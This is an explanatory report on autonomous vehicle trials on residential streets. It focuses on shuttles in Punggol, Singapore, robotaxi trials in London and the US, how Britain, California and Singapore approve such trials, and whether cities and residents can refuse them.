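# Autonomous vehicle trials on residential streets: test sites, community involvement and consent

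## What is an autonomous vehicle test site, and why are trials held where people live?

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that can do all the driving itself, at least in some places and conditions. Companies and public bodies have tested such vehicles on public roads since the mid-2010s, including many streets where people live. One example is Punggol, a public-housing town in north-east Singapore. The Land Transport Authority (LTA), which plans and regulates transport in Singapore, announced three routes for self-driving shuttles there in *New Autonomous Shuttle Services to be Progressively Deployed in Punggol* (2025).

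Residents of Matilda Court, an estate on the first route, see a purple vehicle with five to eight seats, an "Autonomous Shuttle" label and an amber beacon on top. A trained operator rides on board. Much like a small bus, the shuttle runs to a schedule posted at marked stops. Its 10-kilometre round trip takes about 35 minutes and serves a polyclinic and a market. Two companies run shuttles in the town. Grab, a ride-hailing firm, uses vehicles from the Chinese developer WeRide, and ComfortDelGro, a transport group, uses Toyota minivans with technology from Pony.ai. The enthusiast site Land Transport Guru lists eleven vehicles for Grab and five for ComfortDelGro. Some shuttles carry only the operator, because the companies test each route for a time before they take passengers.

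A trial is the use of an autonomous vehicle on a public road to develop it, test it or learn from it. Deployment means offering the vehicle as a regular service. A safety driver (in Singapore, a "safety operator") is a trained person who monitors the vehicle during a trial, from inside it or from a remote station, and must be able to take over. A test site is a road, district or network that an authority has designated for trials, or that companies regularly use for them. It need not be fenced or gated, and in Punggol it consists of the town's own roads.

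An "autonomous" vehicle still depends on people and infrastructure. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021) draws on 50 interviews to examine these dependencies. In an article for The Conversation, Jack Stilgoe writes that they include people who label data, operate vehicles remotely and answer customers' calls, as well as physical and digital infrastructure. A trial on a street therefore tests the staff, software and road together, though residents see only the car.

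### Where a trial ends and a service begins

In Punggol, the formal boundary between a trial and a regular service was the fare. Invited residents began riding free on 12 January 2026. By late February, Grab's shuttles had driven more than 25,000 kilometres autonomously, and LTA announced in *Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol Open for Public Rides* (2026) that anyone could ride from 1 April. Rides would stay free until the middle of the year, when a flat fare of S$4 would begin.

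For more than half a year, any member of the public could ride Punggol's autonomous shuttle while it was still officially being developed into a service. By 12 July more than 11,500 people had ridden, and many of those who answered LTA's surveys wanted to choose their own stops or travel more directly. LTA responded by having Grab pilot on-demand rides before charging fares (*Service Enhancements to Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol*, 2026). Commercial fares would begin when the new service opened to the public in the fourth quarter, according to CNA's *Grab to pilot on-demand autonomous vehicle service in Punggol* (2026). Meanwhile, Grab was testing again on the town's roads. Chen (2026) reported in *AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl* that on 5 November one of Grab's vehicles was trying out a new route for the on-demand rides while the older routes stayed open to passengers.

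Whether passengers pay a fare does not determine whether a shuttle service is a trial, and it makes no difference to pedestrians. Under LTA's plan, a safety operator stays on board after paid service begins, and data collection continues. If a trial is any use of a vehicle that someone intends to learn from, the paid shuttle is also a trial.

Uber and the British start-up Wayve held a launch party in London on 3 September 2026. Early invitations described it as celebrating "autonomous rides in the city for the first time", but the driverless service had not started, as Kersley (2026) points out in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*. The cars still had people in the driving seat, according to the title of CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel*. Six weeks later, the transport writer Christian Wolmar wrote in *London is the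 big test for driverless cars* (2026) that a couple of dozen autonomous vehicles were on test runs around the city, all with safety drivers.

### Four forms of urban experiment

Test sites vary considerably in who is near the vehicles. *Reinforcing and refracting automobility* (Dowling, McGuirk and Sisson, 2024) analyses trials around the world and sorts them into four forms: on-road, test bed, precinct and living lab. Each form relates to the city differently and gives people different opportunities to contest the place of the car in it.

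On-road experiments use public streets with ordinary traffic. The best-known case is San Francisco, where fully driverless tests began in 2020. In early 2023 Cruise, then a General Motors company, was running 30 driverless cars at night in all but the busiest parts of the city.

A test bed, in the narrow sense, is a dedicated facility where engineers control what happens. Singapore has one at Nanyang Technological University, the Centre of Excellence for Testing and Research of Autonomous Vehicles (CETRAN), where every Punggol shuttle had to pass a test on a closed circuit where nobody lives. Some scholars use the term more broadly. *Testing future societies*, by Engels, Wentland and Pfotenhauer, treats test beds and living labs together as tools governments use to steer innovation, and regards both as tests "on and in society".

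Precinct experiments take place in a bounded area such as a campus, a business park or a resort. Grab ran a shuttle for its own employees at one-north, a business and research district in Singapore. Since 2024, WeRide has run shuttles at Resorts World Sentosa, on an island off the city's south coast. Most of the people nearby are staff or guests, and a single landlord or employer can reach them.

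A living lab is an inhabited place where developers try out new technology and residents are meant to help shape it. One example is the Smart Mobility Living Lab in London, which is run by a consortium led by TRL, a British transport research organisation, and partly funded by Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. Unlike "on-road test site", the term "living lab" implies that residents have a role, but the name alone is not evidence that they do.

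Punggol fits two of these forms. Its shuttles run on public roads among general traffic, like the cars in San Francisco. LTA also described its work with residents in terms typical of a living lab. It planned the routes with grassroots advisers, who work with the town's community organisations, and offered the free rides partly to collect residents' views and adjust the service. The consultation it described was about where the shuttles should go.

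### From simulation to the street

Developers usually test first in simulation, then on a closed track, and then on public roads. In simulation, software generates a virtual road and traffic for the driving system to handle. This is cheap and endangers nobody, and engineers can replay a rare event thousands of times with small changes, but the virtual pedestrians behave only as their makers modelled them. A closed track adds real brakes, weather and sensors, but staff still decide who steps into the road and when.

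Britain's Department for Transport set out much the same order in a 2015 code of practice, with most development done in laboratories and on test tracks, followed by controlled testing in the real world with as little risk as practicable. Singapore divides the real-world stage further. Grab (2025) announced that its vehicles had passed the first safety assessment, known as Milestone 1, which allowed them onto public roads. They then drove without passengers while staff mapped the routes, calibrated the sensors, checked the artificial intelligence models and got to know the local traffic, before any residents rode in them. Permits and codes differ between countries, but trials commonly move from controlled to uncontrolled settings.

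Some of the reasons for that last step are practical. A shuttle meant to take people from their flats to the railway station, saving them up to 15 minutes, has to work on the roads between them. Companies also want to operate where there are many customers. London, despite its medieval street plan, is one of the world's largest markets for ride-hailing, according to The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026).

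The technical argument for holding trials where people live is that engineers need to test how the cars handle unpredictable human behaviour. Noortje Marres, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, followed publicly funded British trials in Greenwich, Milton Keynes and Coventry between 2016 and 2018 and wrote about them in *Co-existence or displacement* (2020). She quotes an engineer from Jaguar Land Rover, one of the carmakers involved, who said that his team had always controlled the test environment before and now faced "a massive challenge in predicting how pedestrians are going to react". A test track can use a dummy that crosses at a fixed speed, but it cannot easily reproduce a stranger who hesitates, waves the car on, or steps out to see whether it will stop. Other drivers can also be difficult for the system to interpret. Wolmar overtook one of the London test cars after it stopped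 in a one-way street, apparently because the system could not determine whether a car that was parking was an obstacle.

An incident in Punggol on 5 November shows this kind of learning. A woman and a girl were standing at a crossing on Punggol Field Walk when the lights turned green for them and for a Grab shuttle waiting to turn left across their path. Neither pedestrian moved for about five seconds, and the shuttle began its turn while the crossing was clear. Then the girl set off alone, looking back to wave goodbye to the woman, according to AsiaOne's *Grab reviewing incident after autonomous shuttle fails to give way to woman* (2026). LTA's preliminary data, which Chen reported, indicate that the vehicle detected both pedestrians and tracked them throughout. It braked and steered right when the girl stepped out, and the safety operator then took over and steered further away. The girl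 stopped, and the shuttle passed in front of her.

By that account, the sensors worked, and the weak point was the prediction about two people who had a green light and were standing still. Some online commenters thought a human driver might have made the same assumption, which is plausible. LTA told Grab to stop testing at such junctions during the investigation and said it would review "whether the response to such scenarios should be adjusted". Engineers can now rebuild the scene on a track or run ten thousand variants of it in simulation, but they could not have been sure of thinking of it beforehand. The best argument for testing on public roads is that it reveals cases the engineers missed, though the case revealed here involved a child.

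Marres doubts that street trials deliver as much of this as their organisers promise. In the British trials she studied, organisers spoke of vehicles that would learn to get along with the city, but the tests treated social life only as a series of interactions between a car and another road user. They left out the broader ability of people and vehicles to share a street. In many of the British tests, organisers also closed the roads or paths. Her evidence comes from early vehicles in one country, and it concerns what organisers chose to examine rather than what a street could reveal. Still, it is a reason to ask what any trial is set up to find out.

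Developers in Silicon Valley also argue that their systems improve faster the more cars they run and the more complicated the streets are. Marres did not hear this argument from the people who ran the British trials. Stilgoe objects that it relies on seeing a robot driver as a better version of a human one, whereas autonomous vehicles make different kinds of mistakes and work best in car-friendly places where pedestrians behave predictably. If he is right, the vehicles perform worst on the streets that offer the most to learn, particularly in crowded residential districts.

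Officials also want trials to get the public used to the technology. Ian Forbes, then head of the British government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, told the House of Lords in 2017 that a crucial part of development was "allowing people to experience it". LTA gave the same reason for the free rides in Punggol. Such a trial both tests the vehicle and introduces it to the public, and these aims can conflict because an introduction is supposed to go well.

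### From the first street trials to driverless fleets

The British code of 2015 appeared as testing was starting to move onto city streets. By early 2016 British trials were under way in London, Milton Keynes, Bristol and Coventry. American states removed regulatory barriers to attract developers, and fully driverless tests began in Phoenix in 2017 and in San Francisco in 2020, though some high-profile crashes in those years raised doubts about experiments in public space. Within a few years passengers in both cities could hail a car with nobody at the wheel. By August 2026 Waymo, the driverless-car company that grew out of Google, was established enough for the Las Vegas Raiders, an American football team, to make it their official autonomous ride-hailing partner (Walford, 2026, in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). Trials elsewhere are at a much earlier stage. In the autumn of 2026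 the London cars and the Punggol shuttles still had safety drivers. Depending on the city, residents may live alongside a commercial driverless fleet or vehicles still being trained on local streets.

### Riders and everyone else

About 900 people answered LTA's surveys on the Punggol trials in July 2026, and 99% of them had felt safe and would recommend the ride. But the respondents had just got off a shuttle, and only about 270 of them lived in Punggol. CNA's *Punggol residents concerned about AV safety after two near misses* (2026) reports more mixed views among residents that November. Parents of young children were especially worried, but residents were still open to the trials continuing.

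People who ride in a trial vehicle choose to take part and can stop whenever they like, but most of those who walk, cycle, drive or live along its route never made that choice, and it is not at all clear how anyone could ask them.

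## How is a trial set up, and who has to approve it?

In Britain, an organiser that keeps a safety driver in charge of the vehicle does not need permission from residents, the council or the government. Such a trial requires no permit or approval, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling*, guidance updated in May 2026. California requires a permit before any testing on public roads, and in Singapore the transport authority also decides which roads a developer may use.

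### A British trial with a safety driver

To test self-driving cars on residential streets in Leeds, the law requires a company to have a driver or operator who is ready, able and willing to take back control, whether from the driving seat or from a remote station. The cars must also be roadworthy and insured, and the company commits an offence under the Road Traffic Act if it puts an uninsured car on the road.

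According to the UK government's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the driver in a trial has the same responsibility for the vehicle as any other driver, so the car is not legally "self-driving". The safety driver therefore needs the right class of licence, must keep to the speed limit, and may not watch a screen unless it shows something relevant to the journey, even while the software steers. The company normally needs the agreement of only one outside party, its insurer.

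Almost everything else the government expects of the company is in a code of practice, which Wong, in *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and Automated Passenger Service Pilot guidance*, describes as non-statutory, meaning that it is advice and not law. The government published the first version in 2015, replaced it in 2019 and last revised it on 24 June 2026. According to the revision log on the code's web page, the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), the June 2026 revision was meant to simplify and clarify the requirements for safety drivers, make the terminology more consistent and update contact details. The entry lists no new permit and no change to what an organiser should publish or whom it should consult, so the November 2023 edition remains a good guide on those matters.

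Under that edition of the UK government's *Code of Practice*, the company running the Leeds trial should take each version of its software through the usual sequence, from simulation to track to street, and keep a record of the evidence. The company itself decides when it has done enough to go onto public roads without "undue additional risk to road users".

The government also warns developers not to rely on public trials to cover every situation a system must handle. This is in tension with the technical argument for testing on the street. A company can reconcile the two only if its system already handles everything its engineers could foresee and it uses street trials to look for situations they missed.

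The company then writes a safety case. This should describe the cars, the streets, the safety drivers' training and how the company manages the trial, and include evidence that the company has engaged the authorities and other road users. It should show that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, with more detail where the danger is greater. The government recommends that the company publish a shortened version free of charge and send it to the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, the government unit that also expects to hear about any trial before it starts. No official has to check or approve the safety case, so the published version is the company's own assessment of its trial.

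The recommendations for safety drivers are more detailed. The company should choose people with several years' experience in that class of vehicle, preferably including time in the car on a test track. It should limit their hours, consider putting a second driver on board, and have a way to notice when a driver's attention drifts. Handing control back to a person is a known weak point, so if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car should slow down, stop or drive to a safe place by itself. Safety drivers should also keep looking where an ordinary driver would, to avoid distracting other motorists.

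Each car should carry a recorder that can at least establish who or what was in control. Normally, it should log speed, steering, braking, nearby road users and any intervention by the safety driver at least ten times a second. For an incident, the government suggests fifty times a second, from 30 seconds before it to 15 seconds after. The company should plan to give the police immediate access to this data in a form they can understand without specialist analysis. It should also agree with the authorities in advance how it would pause or end the trial and who would speak to the public.

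The cars' cameras and sensors may also collect data that identifies people on the pavement. The Data Protection Act applies to that data whether or not the company follows the code.

#### Who hears about it

Before starting, the company should talk to every organisation with responsibility for the area, including landowners, the highway authority, the council and the police. It should also talk to members of the public. A council that finds the plan unsuitable can propose an alternative, such as another route, but the code does not give it a veto. The council has more power if the company wants new signs or changes to parking, because the authority responsible for the road must agree to those.

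The government recommends that the company develop a strategy for communicating with the public. The company should explain the trial and its likely benefits, consider how it will affect other road users, and give special thought to children, cyclists, horse riders, and people with impaired mobility, sight or hearing. It should also name a single contact whom people can easily reach. The government does not specify how many households the company should inform, or how long before the cars arrive. A resident who wants more information can make a freedom of information request to a public authority that holds documents about the trial, though the authority may refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests.

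#### What happens to an organiser that ignores the code

A company can publish no safety case, consult nobody and fit no recorder without breaking the law. Like anyone else, it faces prosecution if it runs an uninsured or unroadworthy car, or if its driver drives dangerously. Otherwise, the government says only that failure to follow the code may be relevant to liability in legal proceedings. If one of the five cars injured a child in Leeds and the family sued, their lawyers could use the missing safety case as evidence that the company had been careless. Following every recommendation would not make the company immune from liability.

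This makes the code strongest after an accident and rather weak before one. Companies still have reasons to comply, because they need the cooperation of councils and police, and a company that later wants to carry passengers without a driver will have to convince officials that it is trustworthy. But a family on the route cannot enforce any of the recommendations while the trial is running.

Trials that carry passengers for hire also need the same licences as any taxi, private hire or bus service. Uber and Wayve needed approval from Transport for London (TfL), which runs the capital's main roads and public transport and licenses its taxis and minicabs. TfL approved up to 15 vehicles for a year, with a licensed private hire driver at the wheel, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Popa's *Why London's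 first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) explains that a human has to be in the car because of that licence. TfL had this power because the cars were for hire, and would have had no such decision to make if the same cars had driven the same streets without passengers.

The government permits trials only in the sense that the law already allows them, and no official approves a particular company's test cars. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) could therefore mislead when it says the government "gives permission" for testing, though it is right that TfL has no say.

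### The British pilot scheme for vehicles without a safety driver

If the company in Leeds wants to take the safety driver out, it moves from the code to a separate scheme, which the government launched in May 2026. In 2025 the government had decided to bring forward the passenger-permit part of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, so that small driverless services could start before the rest of the Act takes effect in the second half of 2027. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) dates the permit rules to 15 May and notes that the scheme excludes Northern Ireland, which has its own road-safety law. Officials hope to learn how to regulate such vehicles and want the public to gain confidence in them while numbers are small, according to the UK government's *Interacting with self-driving vehicles*.

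The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) describes a route in which officials examine much of what the organiser of an ordinary trial examines for itself. The company first holds talks with the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, the Vehicle Certification Agency, and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which already monitors lorries and buses.

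The car itself then needs several things:

- **Approval and registration.** The car must normally pass the technical approval that any vehicle needs before registration. Designs without a driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to pass for now, because the government has not yet adapted the approval rules to them.
- **A vehicle special order.** This exempts the car from rules that it cannot obey. The department's example is a regulation of 1986 against leaving a motor vehicle unattended, which a car with nobody in it would break on every journey. The order comes with conditions tailored to the particular pilot.
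- **Listing as self-driving.** The Secretary of State for Transport must judge that the car can safely drive itself in at least some circumstances. The licensing agency can then update the car's registration to show that it is an autonomous vehicle.

To get the order and the listing, the company must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Assessors audit the company's procedures, review its safety case, and run spot tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Remote staff may advise the car, but a car that needs someone to watch it and step in during an emergency does not qualify for the scheme and remains under the code. The company may need to submit any significant software or hardware change to the Vehicle Certification Agency before making it.

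A company that wants to carry passengers also needs an automated passenger services permit from DVSA. This is the stage at which local bodies get a formal say. If the service resembles a taxi or minicab, each authority that licenses taxis in the area must consent. If it resembles a bus, the body that runs the local bus franchise must consent, but in March 2026 only London and Greater Manchester had franchises. Elsewhere, a bus-like service needs no local consent.

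Under the UK government's permit guidance, an authority has six weeks to answer. If it does not reply, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. A reasoned refusal ends the application. The authority can consider factors such as congestion, parking and how well the service fits local transport plans. It does not have to assess whether the car drives safely, which is the national agencies' responsibility. Wong writes that authorities may also impose conditions, but the government describes their formal answer as either yes or no. An authority that wants changes has to negotiate them before the six weeks begin. DVSA sets the conditions, and must also consult the traffic authorities and emergency services that it thinks the service would substantially affect.

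All of these local steps are part of the passenger permit process. A driverless van delivering parcels would need the vehicle order and the listing but no permit, so it would not need the council's consent. People crossing the road in front of the van would still face any risk it posed.

Once a service is running, its operator must report serious incidents to DVSA within 24 hours. These include injuries, collisions, and dangerous events that harmed nobody but could reasonably have led to a crash. A near miss like the one at the crossing in Punggol would probably count. Under the ordinary code, an organiser reports to the police whatever the law requires, and officials may never hear about a near miss. Until the full Act is in force, permits are likely to last no more than 12 to 18 months, and DVSA can vary, suspend or withdraw them.

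The permit scheme does less for residents. The department "strongly" encourages applicants to talk to community groups and to older and disabled people, and asks them to describe any such discussions. Permit holders must put contact details for complaints in and on the vehicle, so that bystanders can complain. The department also suggests that they consider community engagement schemes, but its stated purpose for these is to explain the benefits and win support. Unlike the code for ordinary trials, the permit scheme includes no recommendation to publish a version of the safety case, although the department intends to release some information from the pilots for public scrutiny.

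The UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) gave anyone until 9 September to comment on the principles that will define "safe enough" under the full Act. The consultation covered the national standard, so residents could not use it to object to a service on their own road.

According to Popa, no company had used the permit route when Uber and Wayve launched in London in early September. A month later, TfL had still not published its guidance on when it would consent to a permit, and the London Assembly argued that TfL should have the power to grant permits itself.

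### California's permits

In California, a company needs a state permit to test autonomous vehicles, even with a trained driver behind the wheel of every car. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required one since 2014. Regulations that took effect in April 2018 added a second stage for testing without a driver and a third for deployment.

For the first permit, the company must train its test drivers and show that it could pay damages of up to five million dollars. It must tell the DMV within ten days about any collision that injures someone or damages property. Under the 2018 rules it also had to report every year how often its drivers had taken over from the software ("disengagements"). The DMV published both kinds of report, so San Francisco residents could look up the test cars' collisions, whereas Leeds residents depend largely on what the company decides to release.

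To remove the driver, the company has to certify that the car can operate without one in the conditions it has specified. It must keep a communication link between the car and a remote operator, and give the police and fire services a plan for dealing with the car. It must also tell the local authorities where it intends to test, in writing, which roads it will use, when testing will start, at what hours, and with how many vehicles. The permit does not require the city's agreement.

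A deployment permit allows the company to offer its vehicles to the public outside a test programme. The company submits evidence from its testing and certifies that it considers the vehicle safe for public roads. As with the British code, much of this rests on the company's own word, but the DMV can suspend a company's permits. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. A British organiser running an ordinary trial has no permit to suspend, so the authorities would have to rely on general traffic law or on the company's own plan for pausing.

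Passenger services need separate approval from the California Public Utilities Commission. The commission issues pilot and deployment permits, each available with or without a driver, and a company needs the corresponding DMV permit first. In the pilot stage it may carry members of the public but may not charge them, and in the deployment stage it may charge fares. Charging a fare therefore marks a legal boundary in California, much as it marked an official one in Punggol. For deployment without a driver, the company must submit a passenger safety plan and regularly send the commission data on its trips.

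Residents have their best chance to be heard at the commission, because outsiders can file comments and protests on an application for deployment. In August 2023, after hours of public testimony, the commissioners voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any time of day, despite opposition from city officials. By then the companies had been testing driverless cars on those streets for more than two years, and the state had held no comparable public hearing before the first test cars arrived.

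The DMV proposed revising its regulations in 2025, so the reporting duties in particular are liable to change. Before that proposal, the DMV already dealt with the vehicle and a separate agency with the passenger service.

### Singapore's test districts

In Singapore, the Land Transport Authority (LTA) approves both the vehicle and the area where it is tested. In 2015 it designated one-north, a business park, as the first area for testing on public roads. Developers had previously tested only on private sites. In 2017 Parliament amended the Road Traffic Act, which was written on the assumption that every vehicle has a human driver, so that LTA could authorise trials and attach conditions to them. In 2019 LTA extended the test area to about 1,000 kilometres of road across the west of the island, including large public-housing estates. The Punggol shuttles have since brought testing to the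 north-east.

A developer has to satisfy LTA before it drives on any of these roads. In Punggol that meant the CETRAN test and Milestone 1. LTA also keeps control of the trial afterwards, so it could order Grab to stop testing at some junctions after the near miss. No British body has an equivalent power over an ordinary trial with a safety driver.

The weakness of the arrangement is that LTA, which wants self-driving shuttles to improve transport in towns such as Punggol, also chooses the routes, authorises the vehicles, surveys the riders and investigates when something goes wrong. It may do this conscientiously, and the order to Grab suggests that it is willing to interrupt a trial. Still, a parent in Punggol who thinks the shuttles came too soon has to complain to the body that introduced them. In California that parent could at least file a protest with a commission that does not run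 the service, and in Leeds the council might be sympathetic but would have little power over a trial with a safety driver.

### The regimes compared

The table covers what organisers and authorities have to do, but not what engagement with residents achieves in practice. Several organisers do more than they have to.

| Regime | Who approves | What must be published | Must residents be told or asked? |
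|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: trial with a safety driver | Nobody approves the trial itself. Cars that break construction rules need a special order, and passenger services need the usual taxi, private hire or bus licence. | Nothing. The code recommends a shortened safety case. | No. The code recommends engaging the public. |
| Britain: pilot without a safety driver | The Vehicle Certification Agency and the Secretary of State, for the vehicle. DVSA, for a passenger service, with the consent of the taxi licensing or bus franchising authority where one is needed. | No safety case. Passenger services must give the public information about the service and a contact for complaints. | No. The department encourages applicants to talk to community groups. |
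| California (2018 regulations) | The DMV, for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. The Public Utilities Commission, for passenger services. | Companies report collisions and disengagements to the DMV, which publishes the reports. | Not individually. Companies must notify local authorities before driverless testing, and anyone may comment on an application for passenger deployment. |
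| Singapore: designated test areas | LTA, for the vehicle, the route and the conditions of the trial. | LTA largely decides what to release. In Punggol it announced routes, distances driven and survey results. | Approval rests with LTA. In Punggol it planned routes with grassroots advisers and surveyed riders. |

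## Can a city or its residents refuse a trial?

Cities and residents usually cannot refuse a trial. In Britain, California and Singapore, no resident has a veto, and a city or council can refuse at most a passenger service. People who object have to work through a council, a regulator or an election. In the United States, they often find that the state has already removed their council's power to decide.

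### What pre-emption leaves to an American city

Pre-emption means that state or national law prevents a city from making its own rules on a subject. American cities get their powers from their states, so a state legislature can remove a subject from local control. Texas did so explicitly in 2017, when it barred cities from regulating the operation of autonomous vehicles. California limits cities less directly, through a vehicle code that applies across the state. A city may not pass an ordinance on anything the code covers unless the legislature has expressly authorised it. State agencies also issue all the permits a robotaxi company needs, so a city has none to withhold. Federal law sets safety standards for vehicle design, and neither a state nor a city may impose a different standard on the same feature.

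In *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rubio-Cornejo (2025), the head of Los Angeles's transport department, told the city council what the city could still do about Waymo, which by then had more than 500 cars in a service area of about 120 square miles. City staff met the company in a working group that the mayor had set up, told it about road closures and large events, and asked it to keep its cars out of certain areas. Waymo acknowledged the requests, but the department could not confirm that it had fully complied. The city also wanted to know each car's location, speed and idle time. Los Angeles already uses a shared data format to manage its taxis, but no rule requires autonomous vehicle companies to use it.

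The city has a little more power over particular places. Its airport can set conditions for any commercial vehicle that picks up passengers there. Like other cities, it also decides where vehicles may park and load, and it can close a street to all traffic, but it cannot use any of these powers to turn away one company's test cars.

Beyond that, a council can only try to persuade the state, by testifying, filing protests with state agencies, or passing a resolution in favour of a bill. In April 2026 the City of Los Angeles (2026) backed SB 1246, a state bill that would make a company pay the local jurisdiction up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructed an emergency operation. A city that wants to do more can try passing an ordinance that may not stand, as Minneapolis did.

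### San Francisco and the vote of August 2023

On 10 August 2023, the California commission met to decide whether Cruise and Waymo could charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. The city had been collecting complaints for months, and its fire and transport officials had recorded driverless cars that stopped in traffic, held up buses or got in the way of firefighters. The officials wanted the commission to let the service grow in stages rather than ban it, and to demand better data from the companies before each stage. The commission approved both applications without those stages.

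A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. The DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed. The city's attorney had also asked the commission to put its decision on hold. In October, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits.

Cruise's suspension only partly supports the city's case, because San Francisco had warned mainly about blocked streets and emergency crews, and the October accident was of a different kind. Still, the slower growth the city had asked for would have put fewer cars on the street while the problems came to light. San Francisco did not have the power to make either of the main decisions. One state agency overruled the city, and less than three months later another took Cruise's cars off the road.

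Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand. In March 2024, at about the time the commission approved a further Waymo expansion, San Francisco passed a resolution supporting SB 915, a bill to let local governments regulate autonomous vehicles. The Teamsters (2024), a union representing many professional drivers, congratulated the city. According to Rubio-Cornejo, the bill would have applied to cities with more than 250,000 people, and its author withdrew it. In the same session the governor signed a bill on traffic law compliance and data publication, and vetoed one that would have required agencies to publish specified collision data. Three years after the vote, California's cities still cannot license these vehicles or regulate how they operate.

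### Minneapolis tries an ordinance

Minnesota has no law on autonomous vehicles. Its traffic rules mostly assume that a car has a driver who can answer to the police after a crash. According to MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026), some city council members take this to mean that a company could legally send out empty cars. State senator Scott Dibble, who is drafting statewide rules, thinks that driverless cars cannot legally operate at all under current law. Legislators of both parties agreed in the spring of 2026 that the state needed rules, but they disagreed about the vehicles' safety and economic effects, and no bill passed.

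Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* that Waymo began testing in Minneapolis and St. Paul in November 2025, with fewer than ten cars and a person at the wheel of each. Four of Minneapolis's thirteen council members responded by proposing an ordinance that would require companies to hold a city licence. Each autonomous vehicle would also have to carry a "human safety monitor" who has a driving licence and immediate access to the controls and is paid at least the minimum wage. The rule would take effect in October 2027. Rogelberg found no other American city that had proposed anything similar.

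The ordinance would have changed little about the trial, because Waymo's test cars already had people in them. Its effect would have come later, by preventing Waymo from ever running the cars without a monitor. Waymo called it a "de facto ban", which fairly describes the commercial effect. A robotaxi with a paid monitor costs as much in wages as an ordinary taxi, and the company must also pay for the technology.

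At the public hearing on 22 September, several Uber and Lyft drivers told the council that they feared for their income. Justin Salisbury, a blind resident, said that human drivers sometimes cancelled on him without warning and that he might choose an autonomous vehicle instead. Another resident, Phoenix Stremski, said her Tesla had tried to drive her into a 15-foot ditch during road works. Her car requires its driver to take over in difficult conditions, so her experience is weak evidence about Waymo's system, but it explains why a resident might want someone in the driver's seat.

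A council committee approved the ordinance on 29 September, and the full council adopted it on 1 October by seven votes to six, according to the timeline in Mill City Hall's *Waymo, Big Tech and Democracy* (2026), the notes to a local politics podcast sympathetic to the measure. Council member Elizabeth Shaffer, who voted against it, complained that her colleagues had not waited for the research report they had requested from city staff. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance on 2 October. On 15 October its supporters again had seven votes, two short of the nine they needed to override him. Council member Robin Wonsley, one of the sponsors, said they would try again, as MPR News reported in *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). That same week, St. Paul's council told its planning commission to study the vehicles and suggest safeguards.

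Frey wants the state to take the lead. In MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026), his spokesperson called the ordinance "a bait for the state to come in and pre-empt us". Any city that acts first runs this risk, since a strict local rule gives companies a reason to ask the legislature for a lenient state one. But waiting may not protect Minneapolis either. Mill City Hall's hosts say the governor's advisory council has already recommended a state law that leaves no room for local regulation.

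### San Diego and Massachusetts

San Diego's politicians have used almost every form of protest that California leaves them. On 19 November 2025, two weeks after Waymo announced it was coming, a taxi committee of the regional transit agency voted to oppose the expansion of driverless vehicles and urged the state to give local governments a say (Times of San Diego, 2025). On 15 January 2026 the agency's full board agreed, twelve votes to one, asked the legislature to restore "the right of communities to vote" on the vehicles, and decided to file formal protests with both state regulators (Times of San Diego, 2026).

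The city council followed on 14 September with a unanimous resolution urging state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). The resolution binds nobody outside the council. Local transport officials repeated the demand in November, after California barred Waymo from the state's freeways and an incident occurred at a San Diego trolley station (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026). A year of votes has shown how widely local politicians share the objection, but it has not given the city any new power.

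In Massachusetts, drivers' unions have had more success with the state government. Governor Maura Healey's administration had planned to legalise driverless ride services through an economic development bill. It dropped the provision in the spring of 2026 after union leaders met the state's economic development secretary. Some of those leaders were from the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) retells the Boston Globe report that made this public at the end of November. *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) reports that unions held a rally in Cambridge in October, and that several groups warned the Transportation Committee of economic and safety risks.

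New York's governor also withdrew a proposal in February 2026 to extend autonomous vehicles beyond New York City. So the two refusals that held in 2026 both came from governors. A union with tens of thousands of members can put pressure on a governor across a whole state, which the worried residents of one street or a single council cannot easily do.

### The British local veto

San Diego has been asking for a power that English councils have in a narrow form. They can withhold the local consent that a driverless taxi service needs for its passenger permit. Leeds City Council could therefore keep such a service off its streets, but it could not refuse a driverless minibus on a fixed route, because Leeds had no bus franchise as of March 2026.

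Around Manchester, ten councils license taxis, while the combined authority franchises the buses. A company would therefore need ten consents to run a taxi-like service across the whole conurbation, but only one to run a bus-like service over the same streets. One council's reasoned refusal could leave a gap in the taxi-like service's area. The national agency's taxi-like permits also cover only England, according to Wong, although its bus-like permits cover the whole of Great Britain.

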